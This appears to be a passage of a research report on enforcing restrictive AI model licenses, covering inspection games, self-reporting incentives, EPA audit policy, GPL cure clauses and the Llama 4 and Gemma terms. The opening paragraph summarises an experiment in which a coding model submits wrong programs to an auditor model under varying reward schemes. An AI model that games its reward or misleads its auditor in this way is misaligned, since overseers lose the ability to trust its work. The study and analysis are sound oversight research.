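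They tested this with a small coding model as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote programs or declined to, the auditor wrote tests to expose bugs, and a controller repeatedly chose among eight reward schemes. With the controller, the share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from about 62% to 29%. It ended near 60% under two fixed schemes. On a separate set of tasks, the share was 57% with the controller and 84% under one of the fixed schemes, partly because the solver declined to answer more often with the controller. Each method had only one main training run. As breaches become rarer, a licensor can raise what its compliance staff earn for each one they find, though it can't retrain its licensees.

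### When a catch costs the licensor a customer

In the game so far, the licensor only gains from catching a breach. If the license or the law requires it to cut off every licensee it catches, it also loses those licensees' future fees. The following extension is this report's own.

Let r be the fees the licensor loses through a compulsory termination. Catching a breach is then worth g − r, and an inspection earns x(g − r) − m on average. The licensor is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the breach rate x equals m/(g − r).

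| Fees lost (r) | Net value of a catch (g − r) | Inspection rate | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 20% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 or more | 0.5 or less | 0% | 100% |

When r is 2 or more, monitoring isn't worthwhile for the licensor even if every licensee is in breach, so the licensor stops monitoring and all licensees breach. Below 2, the inspection rate stays the same as r changes, because it depends only on the licensee's payoffs. Someone counting inspections would therefore miss a rise in the breach rate from 20% to 50%.

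One response is to pass the loss on to the licensee. Polinsky and Shavell show that a public authority should add the cost of imposing a fine to the fine itself. In their example from the previous section, a cost of 500 dollars would raise the fine from 4,000 to 4,500 dollars. A licensor could similarly claim its lost fees as damages, though a court would have to award them and the licensee would have to be able to pay.

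A right to cure lets a licensee that fixes its breach keep its license. The licensor then keeps the fees, so r drops to zero and a breach rate of 50% falls back to 20%. But the right to cure also lowers P, because a caught licensee no longer loses the model. If the repair and an extra penalty together cost the licensee 3, the licensor has to inspect two-thirds of its licensees to hold the breach rate at 20%. If a cure costs only 1, less than the 2 that a breach earns, the licensee breaches even when it is certain to be inspected. The licensor then inspects every licensee and collects its 2.5 each time, but the same licensees breach again the next year.

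Offering a cure only to licensees that come forward did most to encourage disclosure in the previous section, but it doesn't solve the licensor's problem. The licensor must still terminate the license and lose the fees when it catches a licensee that stayed silent. It would have more reason to monitor if it could let that licensee keep the license for a price well above the gain from the breach. At P = 5, for example, the licensor would keep its fees and need to inspect 40% of licensees, while coming forward could still cost a licensee much less.

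### Harm to others, reputation and adoption

The value g includes only the licensor's own gain from catching a breach. If a company uses a model for a prohibited purpose and injures people, the licensor may bear none of that loss. Suppose that catching such a breach is worth another 2.5 to the people it would have harmed. If the licensor counted their interests too, g would be 5 and the breach rate would be 10% instead of 20%. A commercial licensor will therefore tend to look harder for unpaid hosting agreements than for dangerous uses by customers who pay on time.

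Concern for its reputation can lead a licensor to monitor more closely. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. In the model, outsiders such as journalists or the government eventually expose the violations that the hospital misses, and these harm it more than the ones it finds itself. A licensor that expects a newspaper to discover a forbidden use has the same reason to find it first. If outsiders rarely discover forbidden uses, though, publicly terminating a license may create the bad publicity that the licensor wanted to avoid.

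A developer that gives away its weights may collect no fees, but it can still lose the users, compatible tools and experienced engineers that each company building on the model brings. This loss is a form of r, and for a developer that releases models mainly to spread them, it may exceed the benefit of catching any hidden use.

Audits can also drive away licensees that have done nothing wrong. Agarwal and colleagues include a loss from challenging a good answer. If the licensor loses f in goodwill by inspecting a compliant licensee, the breach rate becomes (m + f)/(g + f), so f = 0.5 raises it from 20% to 33%. Blocki and colleagues include a loss to the auditor from a harsh punishment policy even if no one is caught, for example because fearful employees are less productive. Strict license terms could similarly put off companies that would never have breached them.

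Privacy raises the cost of an inspection, m. A host can read its customers' requests, but these may contain medical records or trade secrets, and the host may have promised not to look. If the model runs on the licensee's own hardware, the licensor needs access to the licensee's systems, which the licensee will probably resist. If these obstacles double m to 1, the breach rate doubles to 40%.

When several licensors have an interest in the same breach, each may wait for another to act. Suppose a company misuses models from two developers, and a discovery by either one is worth 2.5 to each. For the company to face the same 20% risk of discovery as before, each developer needs to inspect only about 11% of the time. But because each knows the other might inspect, the breach rate has to rise to about 22% before inspecting is worthwhile. As the number of developers grows, that rate approaches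 25%. In this example, free riding does far less damage than lost fees. Free riding may matter more for research into detection methods, since a developer that pays for a new technique can't easily stop its rivals from using it.

### Duties that begin with knowledge

Some duties apply only once a licensor knows about a breach. The 96-hour deadline in the California statute mentioned earlier starts only when the developer discovers a violation, so a developer that doesn't discover one has no duty to revoke the license.

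In the extended game, the cost of such a duty is part of r, since the licensor bears it only if it monitors. When r = 2, the licensor is better off not monitoring. A law meant to produce quick terminations could therefore produce fewer of them than a law that left the decision to the licensor, because a licensor that is free to keep a customer has less reason to avoid finding out what the customer is doing. If a statute also states that licensors have no duty to monitor, failing to monitor does not itself create legal risk.

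Doctrines of willful blindness partly limit this strategy. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court considered a manufacturer that had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The court held that someone is willfully blind, and counts as knowing a fact, if they believe it is highly likely to be true and deliberately act to avoid learning it, but that carelessness isn't enough. Websites don't have to monitor for infringement to qualify for US copyright law's protection from liability, but in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) a federal appeals court held that willful blindness could still amount to knowledge of specific infringements.

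A licensor that never audits anyone would probably not meet the Supreme Court's test for willful blindness, because it isn't avoiding confirmation of a particular suspicion. A licensor that receives a researcher's evidence about a named company and tells its staff not to open the file might meet it. Courts would have to decide whether the doctrine applies to a statute on AI licenses. If it mainly covers ignored tips, it gives licensors a reason to review the evidence they receive, but not to search for violations themselves.

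The law could also make a licensor that failed to look pay for the breaches it missed. If the licensor expects to pay L for each one, the breach rate becomes m/(g − r + L). With r = 2 and L = 1, the rate falls from 100% to 33%, and with L = 2 it returns to 20%. Pfaff and Sanchirico's higher fine for firms that never investigated themselves is based on the same idea. An outside researcher can address the problem more easily by sending the licensor good evidence of a violation, which gives it the knowledge that starts its duty even if it had planned not to find out.

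### Announcing audits in advance

In the basic game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. A licensor could instead announce an audit policy and keep to it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows that an inspector who can do this inspects with the same probability as before, but the other side now complies. In the example, if a licensor credibly promises to inspect slightly more than 20% of licensees, any licensee can expect to lose by breaching.

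How much the licensor gains from commitment depends on what undetected breaches cost it. The basic game sets this cost at zero. If it is 3 instead, 20% of licensees breach without commitment, and the licensor loses an average of 0.6 per licensee. With commitment, nobody breaches, and the licensor pays only for inspections, about 0.1 per licensee. Commitment also makes a heavier penalty useful to the licensor. If the penalty P doubles, an inspection rate of just over 10% is enough to deter breaches, and the licensor's cost falls to about 0.05 per licensee.

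This is the logic behind the classic argument for high fines and few inspections, which the economist Gary Becker suggested in 1968. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an authority that raises a fine from 4,000 to 10,000 dollars can cut the chance of detection from 25% to 10%. The expected fine is still 1,000 dollars, but enforcement costs less. The argument holds only if the authority sets the chance of detection and sticks to it.

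*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. An agency commits to a probability of checking each kind of claim, such as a benefit applicant's statement that they own less than 2,000 dollars in countable assets. Even if applicants respond in the worst way for the agency, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help it. Moonshot AI could apply this to its revenue threshold of 20 million dollars by announcing a probability of checking each licensee that reports revenue below the threshold, set high enough to make underreporting unprofitable.

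A licensor that can commit to an inspection rate won't necessarily aim for full compliance. In the example, if an undetected breach costs the licensor less than 0.5, it does better by announcing a rate slightly below 20%. Every licensee then breaches, and the licensor profits from catching almost a fifth of them. This is most likely to be attractive when the harm from a breach falls on people other than the licensor.

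Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, find a related effect in a model of data deletion. The law requires an AI company to remove people's data from a trained model. Removal makes the model less accurate, so the company chooses how thoroughly to do it. An auditor runs tests and collects a fine if the company fails one. The auditor is always better off if it announces how many tests it will run. But an auditor that cares enough about fines and costs relative to compliance announces fewer tests than it would have run without an announcement, which lowers its costs but leads the company to delete less thoroughly.

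Higher fines improve compliance in this model, but each increase helps less than the last. Lin and colleagues also find that the auditor may inspect less as deletion requests increase, because the company complies less fully and each test becomes more likely to detect a violation. If the same holds for licenses, a small audit program may be enough for the largest breaches but nearly useless for minor ones.

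### Keeping the promise to audit

Once licensees comply, inspecting them wastes money, so the licensor will want to skip inspections. If licensees expect this, they will breach again. Von Stengel points out that the result requires an inspector who can actually commit, for example by using a randomizing device whose odds the other side can verify. An AI licensor could pay an outside auditor in advance to choose licensees by lottery and publish the number of audits. Agarwal and colleagues cite research showing that a separately paid supervisor can restore commitment, although the supervisor may collude with those it watches. They also cite a proposal to keep monitors honest by occasionally planting a violation for them to find.

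The licensor should announce how often it audits but keep the dates secret. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure to its auditor in 12 successive rounds. If the company knows which rounds the auditor will check, it can report honestly in those and add five percentage points in all the others, and the auditor never sees a discrepancy. Under a secret random schedule, the company can no longer be sure of evading detection. The simulation doesn't include payoffs, so it doesn't show whether companies would find this loophole worth using.

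A contract that caps the number of audits creates a similar loophole. In von Stengel's game with two periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain from one undetected violation, the inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability one-third. If it does, the other side can safely violate in the second period. Even an inspector that commits to its policy gets compliance only while it has inspections left. A license that allows one audit a year therefore lets the licensee safely violate its terms from the end of the audit until the end of the year, unless the licensor can return.

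### Dependence on the other party

Evidence against a partner is less useful to a party that can't easily leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this with the roles reversed, so that the company deploying an AI system monitors the vendor supplying it. The vendor decides how open to be to audits and how much to spend on preventing harm. The deployer then decides how closely to watch. If it finds a problem, it can recover part of its losses, but it recovers less when switching vendors would cost more.

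In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, which uses illustrative numbers not estimated from data, the deployer hardly monitors when switching is expensive, and the chance of harm is 37%. When switching costs fall from 9 to 1, monitoring more than triples from its very low level, the vendor spends more on prevention, and the chance of harm falls to 27%. Adding strong independent audits eliminates the harm, and the deployer stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find. The vendor never allows more auditing than buyers require, since extra openness costs money and makes penalties more likely.

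The model doesn't cover licensors who monitor licensees, but its reasoning about dependence applies to them too. A licensor that earns half its revenue from one cloud company has little use for proof that the company broke the license, because it can't afford to terminate the license. In the extended game, this licensor's r is very large. A licensee that runs an open-weight model itself has no reason to keep or share more usage logs than the license requires.

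Burnat and Davidson's remedies include independent audit rights, mandatory incident reports and liability tied directly to harm, all of which work even if the deployer doesn't want to monitor. For AI licenses, the closest equivalent to independent audit rights would be an auditor who has access to the licensee's logs and no share in its fees.

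## Experiments and experience from earlier enforcement regimes

Researchers have tested many of these predictions on other kinds of rule-breaking. They have paid students to steal from one another under light and heavy fines, and studied what firms did after the EPA began reducing penalties for self-reported violations. Free-software developers have tried both automatic license termination and a right to cure violations. The software case is the closest to AI licensing but provides the weakest evidence.

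### Heavier penalties in the laboratory

The penalty paradox is the prediction that a heavier penalty reduces inspections and leaves the number of breaches unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues report that laboratory evidence half supports it, since inspections do fall but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. The studies they cite include two by the sociologist Heiko Rauhut, whose *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) introduced a new design for testing the paradox.

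*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes an experiment of this kind with 196 subjects in Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors for 30 rounds, with new partners each round. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one potential thief, and earned 10 for catching a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the order of the two penalties varied by session.

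The table below compares the inspection game's equilibrium predictions with what the subjects did. The estimated changes come from *Crime and Punishment* (2006), Rauhut's slides on the experiment.

| | Predicted under the light penalty | Predicted under the heavy penalty | Predicted change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft rate | 50% | 50% | None | Down 21 percentage points |
| Inspection rate | 83% | 20% | Down 63 percentage points | Down 15 percentage points |

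In the sessions that began with the heavy penalty, estimated theft was about 48% under that penalty and 69% under the light one. Inspectors adjusted far too little to the change in penalty, checking too rarely when it was light and too often when it was heavy, and the thieves responded to those inspection rates. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime only because people are imperfect strategists.

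AI licensors may be better strategists than these inspectors, who had little money at stake. At the exchange rates in the slides, an inspection cost 10 cents and catching a thief earned 20 cents, while a thief stood to gain 50 cents and risked a fine of 60 cents or 2.50 euros. A company that pays a compliance team has more reason to cut inspections once it stops finding breaches. Behavior also hadn't settled in every session. Where the light penalty came first, theft rose by about 19 percentage points per 15 rounds, apart from the effect of the penalty. The experiment is good evidence that a heavier penalty reduces breaches at first, but weaker evidence about what happens after a licensor has had years to adjust.

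The inspectors in this game also lost nothing by catching a thief, whereas a licensor may lose a customer. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) changed inspectors' payoffs in the opposite direction, giving some inspectors stronger incentives to inspect in an experiment with 200 subjects. The theory predicts less theft and no change in inspections. Theft did fall, but inspections rose as well. This supports the idea that a licensor can reduce breaches by giving the people who look for them a stronger incentive to catch them. By the same logic, a rule that leaves inspectors worse off for catching a breach should increase breaches, though Rauhut didn't test that.

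### Penalties as a signal of monitoring

A more recent experiment found that inspectors can respond to penalties in the opposite way. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three for a single round. One member of each group could take 1,500 points, worth about 9 euros, that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another member, the monitor, saw the sanction for taking the money and then chose a probability of detection between 25% and 85%, with higher probabilities costing more.

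Monitors chose more detection at higher sanctions when a participant had chosen the sanction, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. The experiment doesn't directly test the paradox, because the monitors earned nothing for catching offenders and so had no income to lose as offenses became rarer. They presumably acted to protect the donation or to punish theft. A licensor's staff might behave similarly when a breach endangers people, and more like the Leipzig inspectors when they are looking for unpaid fees.

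Friehe and colleagues told potential takers the sanction but not the chance of detection, and paid them for guessing that chance correctly. On average, the guesses did not vary with the sanction. About a third of the potential takers expected detection to be more likely at higher sanctions, and another third expected it to be less likely. Higher sanctions still reduced taking, but only because takers stood to lose more. If licensees reason the same way, a harsh termination clause won't convince them that anyone is checking, so a licensor that audits has to tell them.

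In one version of the game, a third participant chose the sanction and paid for it, with harsher sanctions costing more. Of the 77 people in this role, 46 chose the lightest sanction and only one chose the harshest. Terminating a license can also cost a licensor fees, so it may threaten termination in the license but rarely carry it out.

### Self-reporting in the laboratory

Unlike the subjects in these experiments, those in Murphy and Stranlund's *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (2005) could confess. The experiment was modeled on self-disclosure policies like the EPA's. Each subject ran an imaginary business and chose its chance of an accident, from 5% to 95%. Riskier production earned more. An auditor checked each business with a known probability and fined the subject for any accident it found.

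Every subject played seven versions of the game. The first had only ordinary audits. In the other six, subjects could also report an accident themselves. These versions differed in the fine for a reported accident and in whether subjects had to pay to learn if one had happened.

Many subjects reported their accidents when the certain fine for reporting was below the expected fine for silence, as Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts. But a lower fine for reporting also made subjects less careful. When subjects learned of accidents for free, the right fine produced many reports without causing more accidents, but when they had to pay to find out, getting many reports always meant more accidents. A business will pay for a check only if the discount for reporting covers its cost, and a discount that large also makes accidents cheaper for the business.

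For AI licenses, this supports giving licensees that come forward a chance to cure the breach, especially if they already know which models they are running. A company that has to trace models through hundreds of software components needs a larger reduction in penalties to come forward, which weakens deterrence. The licensor could avoid this problem by making the check easier, for example with a tool that finds the licensor's model files on a company's servers.

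The experiment studied accidental violations, so it best matches accidental breaches, such as forgetting to include a notice. It is a weaker comparison for a company that knowingly runs a model it has no right to use, or for one that can repair a breach without telling anyone. The subjects also risked a fine, while a licensee may lose a model that its product depends on.

### The EPA's Audit Policy

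The EPA's Audit Policy has applied to real firms facing real penalties since 1995. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe its origins in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). Firms called for protection when, like Coors, they faced fines for violations that their own audits had uncovered. Several states let firms keep their audit documents out of court, and others proposed immunity for firms that reported and corrected violations.

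The EPA instead reduces fines under certain conditions. It waives the whole punitive part if the firm found the violation through a systematic audit, and three-quarters of it if the firm found the violation some other way. The firm normally has to correct the violation within 60 days of finding it, and violations that caused serious harm don't qualify.

The agency honored its offer. Stafford obtained its records for 2001 to 2005 and found that 97% of disclosures with penalty data led to a complete waiver. But few facilities used the policy. In 2005, about 1,500 facilities disclosed a violation, out of roughly 1.1 million that the agency regulated. The agency inspected or evaluated about 21,000 that year, or 1.9%. These figures can't be used to calculate how often facilities were honest, because nobody knows how many of the others had something to disclose. They do show that where inspections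 are rare, very few facilities may disclose violations even when the discount is generous and reliable.

Firms also disclosed mostly minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that firms disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those that regulators detected. According to Stafford, over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and recordkeeping. One explanation is the limit noted earlier, that the discount is worth most when a firm gained little from the violation. Pfaff and Sanchirico also speculate that firms disclosed minor violations as "red herrings" to distract regulators from worse ones. Inspectors may also look for more serious problems than a firm's own audit does. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them, an AI licensor that offered a similar policy should expect to hear about missing notices far more often than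 about prohibited uses.

Stafford's 2005 study compared facilities' compliance with hazardous waste rules before and after the federal policy began, and found that the policy had no significant effect on overall compliance. Its results suggested that state audit laws and policies may have reduced violations. Murphy and Stranlund describe the study as finding that both federal and state policies had a positive effect, but Stafford's own summary is more reliable.

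This result is weaker evidence against the policy than it may seem, because the federal policy applied across the country at once, which makes its effect hard to separate from other changes in those years. And if only about one regulated facility in 700 discloses a violation in a year, even a large improvement among those facilities would hardly affect the overall rate. The study is still evidence against the claim that a discount for self-reporting is enough to transform compliance. The EPA's own formal evaluation, a voluntary survey in 1999, was generally favorable, but it covered only a small number of companies that had chosen to disclose.

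*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that hazardous waste facilities became less likely to be inspected after they disclosed violations, and that the benefit was larger for facilities with poor compliance records. The EPA had earlier declined to promise fewer inspections to firms that audit themselves, calling the idea "fraught with legal and policy obstacles," but regulators seem to have rewarded disclosure anyway. Boston College's *Is Voluntary Disclosure a Signal of Effective Self-Policing?* reports a similar finding for facilities under the Clean Air Act, where regulators took a disclosure as a sign that a firm polices itself well. That trust may have been misplaced, since most disclosures concerned paperwork.

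Stafford also found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations. This fits the theory that firms disclose when they expect to be caught, but it doesn't prove it, because the facilities inspected most often may also be large ones with more violations to find and more staff to find them. Still, the pattern is discouraging for licensors of open-weight models, who have no equivalent of a site visit.

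### Automatic termination in free software

The GNU General Public License (GPL), a software license, has used both strict termination and a right to cure. It lets anyone copy, change and redistribute a program, but whoever distributes the program must also make its source code available on the same terms. A manufacturer that sells a router containing GPL software without offering the source code is in breach.

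Under section 4 of version 2 of the license (1991), a distributor that breaks the terms automatically loses its rights. *Choosing a GPLv3-termination Backport to GPLv2 (KESAP vs. GPLCC)* (Kühn and Sandler, 2019) explains that the loss is immediate and permanent, even if the distributor could easily correct the violation. Only the copyright holders can restore the license.

A large program may have many copyright holders, and some are hard to find. Wintersgill, Stalnaker and colleagues (2024), in *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer*, surveyed 30 American specialists in open-source licensing, 19 of whom had requested or negotiated exceptions to a license. Some requests never started because nobody could identify or reach the copyright holders. A distributor that has lost its rights under version 2 of the GPL can run into the same problem when it tries to have them restored, so it may be unable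 to regain them even if the breach takes only an afternoon to fix.

In *Copyleft Licensing*, Moglen (2017) explains why automatic termination was once useful. Moglen, a lawyer who worked on version 3 with Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, recalls that they had very few resources for enforcement in the early years. Automatic termination gave them leverage over companies that might otherwise have worn them down. By the mid-2000s, manufacturers were putting free software into huge numbers of devices, and one packaging error could end hundreds of licenses at once. Moglen and Stallman worried that this risk would drive manufacturers away, so version 3, released in 2007, included a right to cure.

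Version 2 remained in wide use, most prominently for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to Moglen, some copyright holders used automatic termination to extract money, and others brought poorly prepared lawsuits and lost them. Manufacturers came to fear "copyright trolling" and felt pressure to switch to software with permissive licenses.

Trolling is less likely with AI models, because a single developer usually licenses each one, though someone who bought a failed developer's rights could try it. The pressure to switch is more relevant, because a company that fears sudden termination can choose one of the many models under permissive licenses instead of hiding its use of a restricted one. Strict terms may therefore drive users away without leading to any concealment.

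In October 2017, the Linux kernel's developers announced that they would apply the cure rules of GPL version 3 to their version 2 code. A group of companies led by Red Hat and including Google, IBM and Facebook made a similar commitment the next month. Each commitment binds only those who join it, so a distributor may have 30 days to fix a violation involving one contributor's code and no time to fix one involving another's.

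Both commitments also make an exception for "defensive" action. If a company has already started certain legal proceedings, a copyright holder can enforce the license against it without allowing the 30-day cure period. Kühn and Sandler, whose organization enforces the GPL, object that even a bad actor deserves a chance to fix a violation. They also fear that business disputes unrelated to free software will set bad precedents for the license. An AI developer might want a similar exception for competitors that sue it, but a licensee then couldn't rely on the cure period when its relations with the developer were at their worst.

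### A cure without a confession

Under section 8 of version 3, a distributor that stops all violations gets its license back provisionally, and the reinstatement becomes permanent if the copyright holder sends no notice within 60 days of the violations ending. If the holder sends a notice, the distributor regains the license permanently by curing the violation within 30 days of receiving it, provided this is its first notice from that holder under the license.

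| Distributor's situation | Effect under section 8 |
|---|---|
| It stops and receives no notice within 60 days | Permanent license |
| It receives its first notice from the holder and cures within 30 days | Permanent license |
| It stops, but the holder sends a second or later notice within 60 days | Provisional license, which the holder can end for good |
| It continues the violation | No license |

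Neither route requires the distributor to admit anything. Suppose a manufacturer sells routers without offering the source code and stops on July 1. The 60 days start that day, whether or not the copyright holder knows about the violation. If no notice arrives before August 30, the manufacturer's license is permanent.

Section 8 therefore rewards quietly stopping. In the earlier example of a forgotten attribution, disclosure was cheaper than a quiet fix even if the old breach had only a 1.7% chance of surfacing, because the licensee stood to lose its license. Under a clause like section 8, it would keep the license and lose at most the 2 in damages and other costs, so a quiet fix would be the better choice unless the chance of discovery was above 10%.

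The 30-day rule also protects a distributor that keeps violating the license until someone catches it, so it does little to encourage disclosure. Section 8 is a good rule for its intended purpose of getting software companies to comply, but an AI developer that copied it would have no reason to expect more self-reporting.

### Whether sham compliance followed

Moglen reports that after ten years of GPL version 3, companies had not abused the right to cure through "on again, off again" sham compliance, in which they breach, cure when caught and breach again. He also reports few widespread or persistent violations. He credits the limit on the 30-day rule, which covers only a first notice.

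Moglen has long experience enforcing the GPL and would probably have heard about companies that repeatedly broke version 3 after receiving notices. But he helped write the clause, and he was welcoming the companies' commitment to adopt it. He gives no count of violations or repeat offenders, and there is no control group. Version 2 can't serve as one because the two licenses cover different programs. Version 2 covers the Linux kernel, which alone could explain why it attracted more lawsuits.

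The explanation is also incomplete, because the first-notice limit applies to the 30-day rule but not to the 60-day one. A distributor that nobody notices can violate the license, stop for 60 days, and start again as often as it likes, regaining a permanent license after each pause. An enforcement lawyer wouldn't see those violations. Moglen's testimony is therefore reasonable evidence that a right to cure didn't encourage repeat violations among companies that received notices, but it is almost no evidence about companies that didn't.

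Offering a cure is also safer for GPL violations than for many breaches of AI licenses. The GPL doesn't exclude anyone by location, size or purpose, so a distributor can always comply by releasing the code or ending distribution. A company that an AI license excludes can't comply and keep using the model. A router maker also gives its customers the disputed software, which anyone with the right skills can examine, while a company that runs a language model on its own servers gives them only the model's answers.

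The usual way to cure a GPL violation, releasing the source code, also creates a public record of which program a manufacturer used, even if it never admits to having broken the license. Adding a "Built with Llama" notice has the same effect. But a hospital supplier that stops using a model for a prohibited task leaves no such record, so it could cure the breach under a clause like section 8 without anyone outside the company learning about it.

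## What AI model licenses say about breach, correction and audits

Version 3 of the GPL sets out how a distributor can regain its license after a violation. The custom licenses for Meta's Llama 4 and Google's older Gemma models have no such clause. They let the developer end the license over any breach and do not provide for a warning, a cure period or an audit. But courts might not enforce all of these terms, which affects how much a licensee risks by admitting a breach and how much a licensor gains by finding one.

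### Two licenses compared

Meta's license for Llama 4 took effect on April 5, 2025. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the download page for one of the Llama 4 models, reproduces the license in full. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on April 1, 2026, cover the Gemma models released before Gemma 4.

| | Llama 4 | Gemma models before Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main restrictions | Prohibited uses, 700-million-user limit, "Built with Llama" notice, naming rule, no rights to multimodal models for licensees based in the EU | Prohibited uses, duty to pass the use restrictions on to others, notices on modified files |
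| Warning before termination | No provision | No provision |
| Cure period | No provision | No provision |
| Termination | Meta may terminate for any breach | Google may terminate for any breach |
| Deletion after termination | Llama 4 and any portion of it | All copies of Gemma and of models derived from it |
| Audits or usage reports | No provision | No provision |
| Suspension | No provision | Google may restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms |
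| Breaches the developer has tolerated | No provision | Google keeps its rights even if it delays using them |

Neither license ends automatically when a licensee breaks a term. A company that leaves out a required Llama notice keeps its license until Meta terminates it, whereas a distributor who breaches version 2 of the GPL loses its rights at once. Meta's one exception is that the Llama 4 license ends on the day a licensee files a lawsuit claiming that the model or its outputs infringe the licensee's own intellectual property. A publisher that uses Llama 4 therefore can't sue over the copying of its books without losing its license.

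Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise," any use of Gemma that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. In practice, this right matters mainly when Gemma runs on servers that Google controls.

The list of prohibited uses can also change. The February 21, 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* forbids licensees to use Gemma for illegal activities or to allow others to do so, and Google may update the policy from time to time. A company could therefore unknowingly breach the policy without changing anything it does.

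Meta collects most of its information about licensees before they use the model. On its download page, it asks for the applicant's full legal name, date of birth and organization, including all corporate identifiers. This gives Meta a list of people who downloaded the model from the official page, but no record of what they did with it. In the Llama 4 use policy, as reproduced in AboutCode's database of software licenses, Meta asks for reports of violations. But no term requires a licensee to keep usage records or allow audits, although Contractor and colleagues recommended such terms in 2022 for uses that are hard to detect.

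### What a licensee stands to lose

The two licenses differ most in what a licensee must delete after termination. Google requires deletion of "Model Derivatives," which include modified versions of Gemma and any model the licensee trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. The licensee must delete such a model even though Google claims no rights in the outputs themselves.

Meta's deletion clause covers Llama 4, its documentation and any portion of them. A modified Llama 4 contains much of the original, so the clause probably covers it too. A separate model trained only on Llama's outputs contains none of Meta's weights, and the clause doesn't mention such models.

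This difference affects whether a licensee is willing to disclose a breach. In the earlier example, hiding a breach costs 0.5 and discovery adds a penalty of 2. Suppose a company could replace the base model for 2, but has also trained a model worth 8 on the base model's outputs. If termination means losing only the base model, the company does better by hiding the breach as long as the chance of discovery is below about 38%. If it must delete both models, it stands to lose 10, and hiding is the better choice until the chance of discovery reaches about 79%. A broad deletion clause may deter breaches, but it also gives a company that has already committed one much more reason to hide it.

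Neither developer can easily check that a licensee has deleted anything, because the licenses don't require a certificate of deletion or an inspection. Google's clause also covers only copies in the licensee's "possession or control," so it doesn't require the deletion of copies that the licensee has already passed to its customers.

Google's terms state that Google doesn't give up a right by delaying its use, so a licensee has less reason to hope that Google will overlook a small breach, even one it has known about for some time. A company could tell Google about a missing notice, hear nothing for two years, and then lose its license over the omission. The Llama license has no such clause, which leaves a licensee slightly more room to argue that Meta had accepted a breach.

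Llama licensees must also cover Meta's losses if a third party sues Meta over their use of the model. If a forbidden use has injured someone, a licensee that admits the use gives Meta evidence that could help Meta recover such losses from the licensee.

Under some hosted services' terms, a customer that admitted a breach might also cast doubt on its ownership of work it had already produced. Henderson and Lemley quote Anthropic's consumer terms from May 2024, which gave users whatever rights Anthropic had in the model's outputs, on condition that they complied with the terms. The loss may be small in practice, since Henderson and Lemley doubt that Anthropic had any such rights to give.

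### What a licensee can repair

Neither license gives a licensee the right to keep its license by correcting a breach. A company can still easily add a forgotten "Built with Llama" notice, but a breach of the duty to pass on Google's restrictions is harder to repair.

A company that distributes an older Gemma model has to make Google's use restrictions an enforceable part of its own agreements. Google counts offering the model through a website or an online service as distribution, so this includes a company that runs a Gemma chatbot for its customers. A company that forgot to do this can add the restrictions to its terms for new customers, but it can't make former customers agree to them for copies they already have, so it can only partly cure the breach.

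Some uses that look like breaches are permitted and need no correction. Meta's 700-million-user limit doesn't apply to a company that receives Llama 4 from another licensee as part of an integrated product for end users. A social network with a billion users can't download Llama 4 and build on it without Meta's permission, but it could buy a finished customer-service product that contains the model. So an outsider who finds Llama 4 in use at a very large company can't conclude that the company is breaking the license.

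The easiest solution may be to switch to a different model. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), published on April 2, 2026, announced the first Gemma models under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Google said this would spare developers "the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service." Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) describes a model released under the same license in August 2026 that accepts both images and text. The company in Paris that has no rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models could lawfully use Muse Glimmer instead, if the model is good enough for its product.

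A replacement of this kind makes it cheaper to stop a breach quietly. Suppose switching models costs 1 and the old breach has a 5% chance of surfacing later. Stopping quietly then costs 1.6 on average, compared with 2.9 for hiding the breach if the chance of discovery is 20%, and 10 for disclosing it without a right to cure. The company would therefore switch models without disclosing the breach.

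If a company switches to Gemma 4, any model it trained on the outputs of an older Gemma model remains a derivative under the old terms, so the company would need to train that model again on Gemma 4's outputs. Switching also has a mixed effect on transparency, because a company using an Apache-licensed model has no prohibited uses to hide from the developer but also no duty to display a notice like "Built with Llama" on its website.

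### How many models have restrictions

Some developers still use restrictive licenses, despite Google and Meta's recent choices. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, a 2025 paper by Daniel McDuff and colleagues, examined 1,704,180 listings on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Almost 650,000 of them had a license. Of those, 12.1% had licenses that restrict how people use the model, and 61.5% had open-source licenses such as Apache 2.0 and MIT.

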